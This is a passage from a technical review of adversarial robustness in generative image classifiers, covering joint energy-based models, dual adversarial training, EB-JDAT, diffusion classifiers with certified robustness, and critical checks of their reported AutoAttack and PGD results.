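An ordinary wide residual network, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, reached 95.8%. Grathwohl and colleagues had removed batch normalisation from the JEM, and that alone lowered accuracy to 93.6%, so most of the gap to the JEM's 92.9% is not due to modelling the density. The JEM's images had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 38.4, compared with about 25 for two purely generative models in the same comparison. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of another network, and lower is better.

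### How robust the first models were

Grathwohl and colleagues expected some robustness because their training resembles adversarial training. Both methods use gradients to make an image that strongly activates part of the network, then change the weights to weaken that response. But adversarial training starts from a real image, stays within ε of it and uses the correct label, while the Langevin sampling in their method starts from noise, has no distance bound and seeks images that score highly for any class. The sampling may therefore never produce images as close to real ones as those an attacker would use.

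They tested their model with PGD in L-infinity and L2 and reported that it was considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier but, at many bounds, less robust than adversarially trained ones. Two later papers give its accuracy under AutoAttack. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 40.5% on CIFAR-10 for an L2 bound of 0.5, compared with 75.73% for adversarial training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 4.28% for an L-infinity bound of 8/255, which allows much larger changes. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Jiang and colleagues call the robustness of JEMs "far inferior" to that of adversarial training.

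Later variants seem to do better without training on adversarial examples. Jiang and colleagues report 41.06% accuracy under AutoAttack for JEM++, which changes the sampling to make training more stable. An ordinary classifier has 0% under the same attack, so density training would account for a large gain if the figure is right. There is some reason to doubt it, because another variant, SADA-JEM, kept 43.64% under L-infinity PGD in Jiang and colleagues' tests but only 31.93% under AutoAttack in Yin and colleagues' table, where the smaller L2 bound should have made the task easier. The two groups may have used differently trained copies, but a result that depends this much on the attack still needs an adaptive test.

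### Contrastive images made with PGD

Yin and colleagues wanted to remove the instability of Langevin training and the weakness against attacks at the same time. Their method, dual adversarial training (DAT), appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 under the title *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. Each training step has three parts:

1. The classifier trains on a labelled image that PGD has attacked, as in standard adversarial training.
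2. PGD starts from an unrelated image in another dataset and raises the score of a randomly chosen class for up to T steps. There is no bound, so the image can change completely. The result is a contrastive image, which takes the place of a Langevin sample.
3. The network learns to tell real training images from contrastive ones, using σ(−E(x)) as the probability that x is real, where σ is the sigmoid.

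The third part uses binary cross-entropy. An image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently on this binary task has almost no effect on the weights, so the energies do not reach extreme values as they can in a JEM. However, the network no longer learns a density. It learns which images belong to the dataset but not how often they occur. Yin and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the energy is zero for every possible real image, whether common or rare, and at least zero everywhere else.

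At this optimum, the scores for real images equal log p(y|x). Any classifier can meet that condition on the energy by subtracting its log-sum-exp from all its scores, which doesn't change its predicted labels. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the generative term to correct labels on real images. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training instead helps the generative training, keeping it stable by limiting how quickly the scores change with the image. In their ImageNet experiment, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude when the classifier was trained on clean images.

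They start from an adversarially trained network and add the generative term in a short second stage, with the batch normalisation statistics frozen. The second stage took 26 epochs on CIFAR-10, after 300 epochs of adversarial training, and about one epoch or less on ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, with L2 bounds of 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets and 3.0 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

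| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Adversarial | 92.43 | 75.73 | 28.41 |
| | DAT, T = 40 | 91.92 | 75.75 | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Adversarial | 72.16 | 47.78 | 23.59 |
| | DAT, T = 45 | 65.76 | 45.94 | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.91 | 39.96 | 15.12 |
| | DAT, T = 15 | 61.31 | 39.96 | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | Adversarial | 71.25 | 45.86 | 37.33 |
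| | DAT, T = 30 | 64.45 | 45.84 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Large | Adversarial | 78.25 | 33.38 | 44.46 |
| | DAT, T = 110 | 75.78 | 56.40 | 3.29 |

In every case, the images improve greatly but clean accuracy falls, by between half a point and almost seven points. The best FID, 3.29, is about the same as the 3.30 of VAR-d16, a purely generative model which has 50% more parameters. More PGD steps improve the images further but make the classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-10, raising T from 40 to 50 lowered the FID to 7.57, clean accuracy to 90.72% and robust accuracy to 74.65%.

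Robust accuracy hardly changes in three of the five comparisons and falls by almost two points on CIFAR-100. It appears to rise by 23 points for ConvNeXt-Large, a recent convolutional network, because the attack norm used in training changed. The starting network was trained against L-infinity attacks, and the second stage used L2 attacks, the kind in the table. When Yin and colleagues ran the second stage with L-infinity attacks instead, accuracy under L2 attacks was 33.40%, practically the same as for the starting network, and accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 4/255 fell from 59.40% to 57.94%.

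### The energies of clean, attacked and generated images

Jiang and colleagues began by measuring energies. For several CIFAR-10 classifiers, they calculated how far PGD moved the energy of each image, and compared the average with accuracy under the attack:

| Classifier | Mean energy difference | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06 |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28 |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.64 |
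| Adversarial training with PGD | 1.46 | 55.08 |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10 |

(TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version.) They also plotted the energies of generated images, which overlapped with those of real images much more in JEMs than in adversarially trained networks. From this they concluded that a network could be accurate, robust and generative at once if the energies of clean, attacked and generated images matched.

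The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The cross-entropy loss is itself a difference of two energies:

−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Their plots use the joint energy E(x, y), which is minus the score of the correct class. If an attack barely changes that score, the classifier is usually robust to it, so the association in the table is close to true by definition. The energy difference also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a network's scores by two would halve the difference without changing any predicted label.

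Jiang and colleagues also assume that adversarial examples lie in regions of high energy and low density. An attack tends to raise the joint energy of the image and label, which fits this assumption, but it can lower the energy of the image alone, E(x). Yin and colleagues report that Mirza and colleagues found this effect in 2024 for untargeted attacks, which means the model assigns the attacked image a higher probability density than the original. A detector that rejects high-energy images based on E(x) would miss these attacks.

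### Aligning the energies

The method of Jiang and colleagues, energy-based joint distribution adversarial training (EB-JDAT), adds up three gradients in each update of the weights. The density gradient is that of a JEM, with Langevin samples. The classification gradient is cross-entropy on adversarial images. What is new is a gradient for the energy gap between each training image and an attacked copy. To make the copy, the method perturbs the image within 8/255 and takes five steps that lower the joint probability of the image and its correct label. The weights should then change so that the gap shrinks:

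min over θ of the average of [ max over x̃ within the bound of E(x̃) − E(x) ]

where x̃ is the attacked copy. The formula that the paper prints for this weight update has the opposite sign if one reads it in the same way as the formula for the density gradient, and would widen the gap. Anyone who reproduces the method should check the published code on this point.

The paper builds one version of its method on JEM++ and another on SADA-JEM, both with a WRN-28-10 network. The SADA-JEM version was the best overall. On CIFAR-10 it had 90.39% clean accuracy, 66.30% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and an FID of 27.42. On CIFAR-100 it had 68.35% clean and 35.63% robust accuracy. On a 100-class version of ImageNet at 64 by 64 resolution, the JEM++ version had 63.02% clean and 32.40% robust accuracy. The introduction gives 68.76% as the AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10, but the results table lists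 that number under PGD with 20 steps and gives an AutoAttack average of 66.12% over three runs.

In the EB-JDAT paper's comparison, nine adversarial training methods on the same type of network had AutoAttack accuracies of 50.23% to 55.52%, all more than ten points below EB-JDAT. EB-JDAT needs no generated training images and took 67 hours to train on one consumer graphics card. The overall CIFAR-10 record is still about nine points higher than EB-JDAT's.

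### How much the generative term adds

Both groups switched off parts of their training loss on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues report results for an L2 bound of 0.5, and Jiang and colleagues report results for the JEM++ version with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Paper | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Adversarial training only | 92.34 | 75.73 | 33.04 |
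| | With generative term | 92.68 | 75.93 | 15.35 |
| | With generative term and milder augmentation for it | 91.86 | 75.66 | 9.07 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Adversarial classification only | 88.95 | 62.96 | 173.53 |
| | With energy gap | 89.84 | 64.69 | 42.57 |
| | With energy gap and density | 90.37 | 64.61 | 39.67 |

(Augmentation means random changes, such as cropping, that training applies to the images.)

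In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the generative term changed robust accuracy by +0.20 or −0.07 points, at most 20 images in 10,000. The network had nearly all its robustness before it learned to generate. The first row is the network before the second stage, so the experiment lacks a control that continued adversarial training alone for the same extra epochs. That control would show whether the generative term holds back an improvement or prevents a decline. Yin and colleagues also chose the final network of the second stage by its FID, so stopping at a different point might have given slightly higher robust accuracy.

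Jiang and colleagues combined a classification term, an energy-gap term and a density term taken from JEM. Adding the density term to the other two lowered robust accuracy by 0.08 points, which is not a measurable effect because their repeated runs varied by about 0.2 points. The energy-gap term added 1.73 points and made the network a usable generator, but it uses adversarial images, so it could equally be called a form of adversarial training. The 1.73-point gain is also uncertain, because the run with classification alone collapsed at epoch 41 of 100 and may have had less than half the training of the others.

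The run trained only to classify adversarial images reached 62.96%, 7.4 points above the best adversarial training method in the paper's main comparison. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe this run as standard adversarial training. Most of EB-JDAT's lead over those methods therefore comes from something other than its energy terms. The cause could be how the training generates adversarial images or other settings inherited from JEM++, but the ablation does not separate these.

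Without adversarial examples, density training raises robust accuracy against L-infinity attacks from zero to between 4% and 41%, depending on the variant and on how much one trusts the attacks used to measure it. When the network also trains on adversarial examples, the generative term improves the generated images but has little effect on robustness.

### Do the results of 2026 hold up?

Jiang and colleagues ran their attacks "without any defense specific adjustments", but checked for masked gradients. Accuracy was 80.28% at a bound of 4/255, 64.46% at 8/255, 30.63% at 16/255 and 2.29% at 32/255. It was 68.43% after a single attack step and 64.32% after 50. Averaging the gradients over random draws made little difference at 8/255. These results suggest that the gradients point in a useful direction for an attacker.

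Other results from the same checks are harder to explain. AutoAttack's third component, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a label, left accuracy at 90.52%, about the same as on clean images, while the gradient attacks in the same battery fooled the network on more than a quarter of the images. Either the third component was set up badly or something about this network makes it fail. AutoAttack as a whole was also barely stronger than PGD with 20 steps. The JEM++ version's accuracy was 64.78% under AutoAttack and 64.88% under PGD, whereas switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the strongest competing method's accuracy by 4.6 points.

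Adversarial images made on a separate, adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 39.06%, far below the result under white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box one as a warning sign of masked gradients. But the paper does not state the perturbation bound for this test, and TRADES fell to 22.57% in it, compared with 56.10% under direct PGD in the energy comparison. The bound was probably larger than 8/255, in which case the 39.06% is not evidence for or against masked gradients. Repeating the transfer test at 8/255 would settle this. A targeted attack on the difference between two scores, run once for each wrong class, would be a good second test because the published breakdown has no result for one.

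Asymmetrical adversarial training, an earlier defence from the same line of work as DAT, shows why such tests matter. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde proposed it in 2020. They trained a separate detector for each class to recognise clean images of that class and to reject images of other classes that PGD had perturbed to fool the detector. The training is asymmetrical because PGD perturbs only the images to be rejected. The detectors could also serve as a generative classifier, which picks the class whose detector responds most strongly. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this defence in section 16 of their paper. Although the detectors had trained on PGD images, the original evaluation overstated their robustness because its attacks missed adversarial examples within the bound.

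The generative term of DAT has the same asymmetry, since real images stay clean and PGD changes the images to be rejected. But Yin and colleagues do not rely on this term to protect the predicted labels from attack. The labels come from scores trained directly on adversarial examples, no detector rejects any input, and AutoAttack targets the same deterministic network that makes the predictions. Yin and colleagues also claim no more robustness than their starting networks had from adversarial training, so a better attack could disprove little. Their classification results therefore mostly avoid the earlier problem, though they include no attack designed for DAT.

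The network was also tested as a detector of foreign images, with CIFAR-100 supplying the foreign images. A random CIFAR-10 test image got a higher top class probability than a random CIFAR-100 image 87% of the time when neither was modified, and 65% of the time after PGD had changed the CIFAR-100 images by up to 1.0 in L2. PGD was the only attack in this test, so 65% is an upper bound that a stronger attack of the same size could lower.

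### Noise

The 2018 claim also covered white noise. Yin and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on 15 common kinds of image corruption. Compared with adversarial training alone, adding the generative term with T = 40 lowered the error on images with Gaussian noise from 21.30% to 20.52%, and with shot noise from 17.14% to 16.36%, so any benefit against noise was less than one percentage point. The average error over all 15 kinds rose from 19.63% to 19.84%.

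Yin and colleagues' network separated real images from uniform noise better by energy than by class probability. The original JEM was usually more confident about the noise, giving a random test image a higher top class probability than a noise image only 12% of the time, according to a figure Yin and colleagues took from Augustin, Meinke and Hein. The real image had the higher probability 89% of the time with their own network and 85% with adversarial training alone. When they compared energies instead, the figure rose to 99.95%, and it was still 99.83% after PGD had altered the noise by up to 1.0 in L2.

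Pontes-Filho and Liwicki wanted a classifier that responds only to real images. A threshold on this energy would come close to that for pure noise, but it is less useful for realistic pictures. When the foreign images were photographs of house numbers, the energy ranked the CIFAR-10 image first 80% of the time, compared with 96% for the class probabilities.

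## Diffusion and autoregressive models used as classifiers

A diffusion classifier uses a generative model to choose the label, whereas a joint energy-based model learns to generate images but labels them with an ordinary forward pass. Many diffusion models take a label as input so that they can generate, for example, a cat on request. The classifier runs such a model with every possible label and picks the label with which the model best removes noise from the image. Several groups proposed this method in 2023, and *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied it to adversarial robustness.

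### Choosing the label that best predicts the noise

To classify an image x, the method draws Gaussian noise ε and mixes it with the image:

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε

where t sets the noise level, and α_t and σ_t are the shares of image and noise. For each label y, the diffusion model then predicts the noise from x_t, t and y. Let L_y be the squared error of this prediction, weighted by noise level and averaged over many levels. The classifier picks the label with the smallest L_y, and the class probabilities are

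p(y|x) ≈ exp(−L_y) / Σₖ exp(−Lₖ)

With only two labels and average errors of 12 for "cat" and 14 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 0.88.

This approximates Bayes' rule because −L_y, apart from a small constant, is a lower bound on log p(x|y). Training a diffusion model raises that bound. If all classes are equally common, substituting the bound for log p(x|y) in Bayes' rule gives the formula above. Chen and colleagues assume that the gap between the bound and the true value is zero. A gap that is the same for every label would also suffice, because it would cancel. But training on ordinary images guarantees neither condition for images that an attacker has altered.

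A diffusion classifier's label depends only on the denoising errors. This avoids one weakness of GBZ, the latent-variable classifier that Tramèr and colleagues broke, whose labels came almost entirely from a small separate network.

The main drawback is that classification is slow, since the network runs once for every combination of label and noise level. On CIFAR-10, it took 9.76 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an ordinary classifier. Using fewer noise levels barely changed clean accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the last layer so that one run predicts the noise for all ten labels. When they trained this version in the usual way, its predictions for different labels were almost identical and its accuracy was only 60%. Training it to copy an existing diffusion model worked better.

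A follow-up paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), reduced the computation in another way, by using the same noisy images for every label. The error depends heavily on the particular noise, but much of that variation is common to all labels and cancels when they are compared. With this change, eight noise levels were enough to maintain accuracy. For datasets with many classes, the method also discards unlikely labels early. According to Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *AMRM-Pure*, Mei and colleagues found a further shortcut by redesigning the diffusion model to turn an input image into an easily distinguished image that represents its label.

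### Accuracy under attack

Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on 512 random CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with L-infinity and L2 results from AutoAttack for most of the models. The last column is for StAdv, an attack that slightly distorts the shape of the image.

| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
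| Robust diffusion classifier (RDC) | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
| DiffPure with a separate classifier | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 12.89 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 | 0.05 |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HybViT | 95.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

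The plain diffusion classifier is much more robust than the original JEM, and neither was trained on adversarial examples. Under L-infinity attacks, it is 35 points behind the network trained against those attacks. Under L2 attacks, it beats that network but not the one trained against L2 attacks.

The last two rows show that a good generative model is not enough to make a classifier robust. HybViT is trained to both denoise and classify images, but it classifies them with an ordinary forward pass. It is the closest model in the table to the bidirectional networks of 2018 in design, and its robust accuracy is zero. The score-based generative classifier, unlike HybViT, applies Bayes' rule. It uses a close relative of a diffusion model and computes log p(x|y) by integration instead of averaging denoising errors over random noise, but its robust accuracy is also zero.

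Averaging over noise may therefore be essential, but it is not sufficient. Chen and colleagues also trained their ten-label network directly with cross-entropy. It reached 82.48% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under attack, and the images it generated looked like noise. They suggest that a network has to learn robust features to denoise images but not to minimise cross-entropy. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, training only to classify noisy images also failed to replace diffusion training.

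As theoretical support, Chen and colleagues derived the optimal diffusion model for a finite set of images. The resulting classifier compares an input with weighted averages of the real images in each class, and it kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack. But they define "optimal" over the training and test images together, so the model has memorised the images that the attacker alters. An image changed by 8/255 per pixel is normally still much closer to its own original than to any image of another class, so the result provides little evidence of robustness on new images.

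### Moving the image before classifying it

RDC gets most of its L-infinity robustness from a step called likelihood maximisation. Before classifying an image, RDC adjusts it to lower the denoising error computed without a label, which should make the image more probable. The adjustment takes five gradient steps and may change each pixel by at most 8/255. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of purification. The step raised RDC's robust accuracy from 35.94% to 75.67%, and applying it before a separate classifier gave 71.68%.

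RDC's lead over the adversarially trained network is 4.77 points, or about 24 images, and each figure has a sampling error of about two points. Adversarially trained networks have since reached 75.28% on the full test set of 10,000 images. On CIFAR-100, RDC had 53.12% robust accuracy, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network tested, but the test used only 128 images. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, RDC led by 1.76 points on 256 images, which could easily be chance.

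Likelihood maximisation also makes RDC harder to attack, and a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. DiffPure, an earlier diffusion purifier, was first evaluated with an approximate gradient through the diffusion process. Chen and colleagues calculated the exact gradient by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, averaged it over random draws and used larger steps. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 71.29% to 44.53% at the same L-infinity bound.

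Memory limits prevented an exact-gradient attack on the full RDC. Each of its five steps already uses a gradient, so an exact attack needs second derivatives, and there was enough memory for only one step. With one step, accuracy was 69.53% under the exact gradient and 69.92% under BPDA, which treats the step as if it left the image unchanged. This difference of two images is good evidence that BPDA works well against one step, but errors in the approximate gradient could build up over five, and the headline accuracy of 75.67% was measured with BPDA alone.

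Other checks are less reassuring than they look:

- An attack that also tried to keep the unlabelled denoising error low left 77.54% accuracy, so it was weaker than BPDA.
- An attack that matched the class scores of a real image from another class left 90.04%. That is one more correct image than without any attack, so the attack did nothing and is no evidence of robustness.
- Averaging gradients over one, five or ten random draws left the same 68.75% accuracy each time, on only 64 images.
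- StAdv did not lower the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy at all, although it fooled the adversarially trained networks on about 95% of images. The classifier may really tolerate such distortions, or the attack may have failed.

The results also depend on randomness. Likelihood maximisation normally uses one random noise level per step. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all the noise levels instead, the accuracy of the separate classifier applied afterwards fell from 71.68% to 2.34%. They attribute this to the random version smoothing the classifier's decision boundary, not to randomness hindering the attack. The same change had less effect on RDC, lowering accuracy from 80.07% to 73.24% in the slower version that runs each label separately.

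The plain diffusion classifier has no such loop, so AutoAttack can use its gradients directly. Its 35.94% is therefore the more trustworthy figure for what a diffusion model achieves as a classifier. RDC's 75.67% still needs to be tested with an attack that uses full gradients through all five steps. Chen and colleagues designed and ran all of these tests of RDC themselves.

Shorter diffusion processes make full gradients more practical to compute. The purifier in *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) needs only 29 steps on ImageNet, compared with a total of 620 over eight runs for an earlier purifier. It takes 1.08 seconds per image instead of 47, and attackers can backpropagate through the whole process. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 44.23%. The best adversarially trained model on the public leaderboard has 62.12% at the same bound, although Nguyen and colleagues call their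 result a record for both purification and adversarial training.

### How the certificate works

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given distance changes the label, so it doesn't depend on how strong an attack was tested. Chen and colleagues first derived one for the plain diffusion classifier, which averages its denoising errors over Gaussian noise. When an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy images shifts but still largely overlaps the original. As long as the denoised images stay within the valid pixel range, this overlap means the average error can change only slowly.

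This gives a Lipschitz constant K, the most that any class probability can change per unit of L2 distance. Suppose that the predicted class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. A perturbation of length r lowers the first by at most Kr and raises the second by at most Kr, so the label is safe if

r < (p_A − p_B) / (2K)

For the model used in the paper, the radius cannot exceed 0.39, even when p_A is 1 and p_B is 0. The average radius was 0.156, less than a third of the usual L2 bound of 0.5. The radius is very conservative because the proof must assume that the probabilities change at the fastest possible rate throughout.

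To get larger radii, Chen and colleagues used randomized smoothing, a general method that works with any classifier:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times.
2. Classify every noisy copy and count the votes for each label.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the true vote share of the winning label and an upper bound p_B on that of any other.
4. Certify that the winner stays the same within the L2 radius R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

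Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.977 and p_B = 0.023, the radius is 0.5. If p_B is 1 − p_A, the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which Ford and colleagues also derived for the distance from an image to the nearest error of a linear classifier. For the majority vote, this distance is a guaranteed minimum. Because the vote shares are estimates, the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

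Smoothing requires a base classifier that works on noisy images, but the plain diffusion classifier is designed for clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore derived a lower bound on the log-probability of an already noisy image. Their best version first denoises the noisy image without a label. It then adds more noise to the same noisy image and denoises it again under each label. It chooses the label whose denoised images are closest to the first one.

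The table shows the percentage of images that this classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given size. The comparison method, DensePure, also uses a diffusion model and smoothing, but it denoises the image and then passes it to an ordinary classifier.

| Dataset | Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion classifier | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
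| | DensePure | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Diffusion classifier | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
| | DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |

The comparison used 512 test images from each dataset. It is some of the best evidence for classifying with a generative model, since both methods use diffusion and neither result depends on attack strength. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion classifier did better than DensePure, even though DensePure had extra training data. The ImageNet comparison is less fair because the purification methods used small convolutional networks. DensePure's clean accuracy was only 37.7%, compared with 54.4% for the diffusion classifier at the two smaller radii.

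The number of votes also limits the radius. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 votes per image on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the usual number. At the customary confidence of 99.9%, even a unanimous vote with σ = 0.25 certifies at most 0.80. More votes would help, but the cost is already enormous. The best CIFAR-10 results used 1,000 noise levels and ten labels for every vote, which makes 100 million network evaluations per image. (The paper gives a billion, although its own formula yields 100 million.)

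The certificate does not confirm RDC's 75.67% robust accuracy, because it applies to a different classifier, the majority vote over noisy copies, and covers L2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 includes every L-infinity change of up to 2.3/255, but the attacks on RDC allow changes of up to 8/255. Smoothing turns the diffusion model's accuracy on noisy images into a guarantee, and the proof does not depend on how well the model estimates p(x|y).

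### Diffusion features without adversarial training

A cheaper approach is to keep a diffusion model's internal features and train a small classifier on them. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, used diffusion models that had trained without labels. They added noise to an image, ran it through the frozen network and trained either a linear layer or an attention layer on the activations of one block. Training involved no adversarial examples. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, where t is the diffusion step and APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack:

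| Classifier on block 8 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, t = 10 | 81 | 60.64 | 59.55 | 4 |
| Linear, t = 30 | 77 | 49.19 | 40.93 | 5 |
| Attention, t = 50 | 81 | 34.05 | 33.40 | 46 |
| Attention, t = 90 | 73 | 39.43 | 44.38 | 56 |

The linear classifiers look robust under PGD but lose nearly all their accuracy under AutoAttack. The attention classifiers show the opposite pattern, which should be impossible in a consistent evaluation because AutoAttack includes APGD and so cannot leave more images correctly classified than APGD alone. The classifier adds fresh noise each time it runs, which may have disrupted AutoAttack, or the tests may have used different images or settings. It is also suspicious that ten steps of PGD left accuracy almost unchanged while a single FGSM step reduced it substantially.

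Huang and colleagues re-tested the attention classifier with t = 50. Averaging the gradients over the random noise lowered its accuracy from 46.0% to 17.3%, so most of the reported robustness came from a weak attack. Yagoda and colleagues had presented their method as an alternative to adversarial training that takes less compute, without claiming that it works as well, but the re-test makes it much less attractive. The ImageNet figures in their paper, 46.3% for a linear classifier and 39.0% for an attention classifier, come from PGD with ten steps and should be re-tested in the same way.

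### Diffusion features with adversarial training

Generative models have helped more as a supplement to adversarial training. Huang and colleagues, whose classifiers learned to match a diffusion model's features during adversarial training, also varied the number of generated training images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent:

| Generated images | Network | Adversarial training alone | With diffusion features |
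|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 71.31 | 72.03 |

The features helped most when there were no generated images. With a million of them, doubling the length of adversarial training raised accuracy from 63.35% to 63.96%, nearly as much as the features did. The extra images account for a much larger improvement, although the results being compared also differ in network and training length.

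However, the features add only about 4% to the training time on CIFAR-10, and they raised clean accuracy in every comparison. They helped more against attacks in a norm that training had not covered. In the run without generated images, accuracy under L2 attacks rose from 62.28% to 66.10%.

Huang and colleagues also tested the bidirectional idea more directly by adversarially training a diffusion model's encoder as a classifier. It reached 87.77% clean and 55.76% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was half a point higher than that of the convolutional network trained from scratch, and two points lower than that network achieved with diffusion features as a training target. Starting from weights trained to generate images thus made little difference to robustness.

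The type of generative training seems to matter. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion features with those of a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. Training collapsed within a few epochs, as it did with features from two models that do not generate images. Dou and colleagues found that tiny adversarial changes badly disrupt a masked autoencoder's reconstructions. A masked autoencoder usually receives clean patches, whereas a diffusion model has to extract an image's content from noisy input.

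### Noise, corruptions and misleading cues

The certificates are also evidence of robustness to white noise. With σ = 0.25, a certified radius of 0.5 requires the classifier to label at least 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly. The clean accuracies suggest that the 0.5 column used this noise level, in which case 70.7% of the CIFAR-10 images met this requirement. Such noise has a typical L2 length of 13.9, so the classifier handles random changes about 28 times as long as the certified radius. This result on noise is much stronger than any in the 2018 bidirectional study.

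Other corruptions are harder to detect with a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues found that the model's likelihood estimates separated clean CIFAR-10 images from those with Gaussian noise or blur, but not reliably from those with fog or frost. A detector based on these estimates would miss many changes that make an image look quite different.

*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024) compares generative classifiers with people. According to Huang and colleagues, it found that these classifiers tend to misclassify the same images that people do. It also found that training an ordinary classifier on images with diffusion-like noise made it rely more on shape but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. Training noise therefore does not fully explain what makes diffusion classifiers distinctive.

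*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* deals with misleading cues, such as a background that usually goes with one label. Suppose 95% of ships in the training images are on water and 95% of lorries are on roads. A discriminative classifier can get most labels right from the background alone, so training does little to make it learn what a lorry looks like. A generative classifier has to model both the vehicle and the background.

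If shape and background contribute independently, the background shifts the log-odds between the labels by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 nats. If a lorry's shape contributes 10 nats towards "lorry", a lorry on water still gets that label, by a margin of 7.1 nats.

An attacker can change individual pixel values as well as the background. For a lorry on a road, the margin is 12.9 nats. If the attacker can shift the comparison by 0.005 nats through each of the 3,072 pixel values, the total shift is 15.4 nats and the label changes, although the image still looks like a lorry on a road. Good results on shortcuts show that a classifier uses more of the relevant information, but not that its scores are stable when someone changes every pixel in the worst direction. Agreement with human errors has the same limitation, because it is measured on images that nobody has optimised against the classifier.

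### Autoregressive models and text

An autoregressive model predicts one element of its input at a time. For an image the elements are pixel values, and for a text they are words or parts of words. Such a model can also classify, since the probability of the whole input under label y is a product:

p(x|y) = p(x₁|y) · p(x₂|x₁, y) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂, y) · …

To decide whether a film review is positive or negative, the classifier computes this product once for each label and applies Bayes' rule. The product is the model's exact likelihood, whereas a diffusion classifier uses a bound. A transformer can compute all the factors for one label in a single forward pass, which takes far less compute than averaging over hundreds of noise levels, as a diffusion classifier does.

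Autoregressive text classifiers lack the averaging over Gaussian noise that the diffusion certificates depend on. A text attacker replaces, inserts or deletes words, so the usual L-infinity and L2 bounds on pixel values do not apply. Replacing a word changes the conditional probability at that position and can change the probabilities of all later words, because their predictions depend on it. A small edit could therefore greatly change the comparison between labels. Robust accuracies and certificates for images do not carry over to text. Comparing generative and discriminative transformers on text would require the same editing limits for both and attacks designed for each model.

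## Networks with feedback connections and local learning rules

An ordinary classifier sends signals from image to label and sends errors back only during training. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) note in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* that feedback connections often far outnumber forward ones in the sensory areas of mammalian brains. Several groups have therefore tried to make artificial networks more robust by adding feedback. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki similarly drew on neuroscience in 2018.

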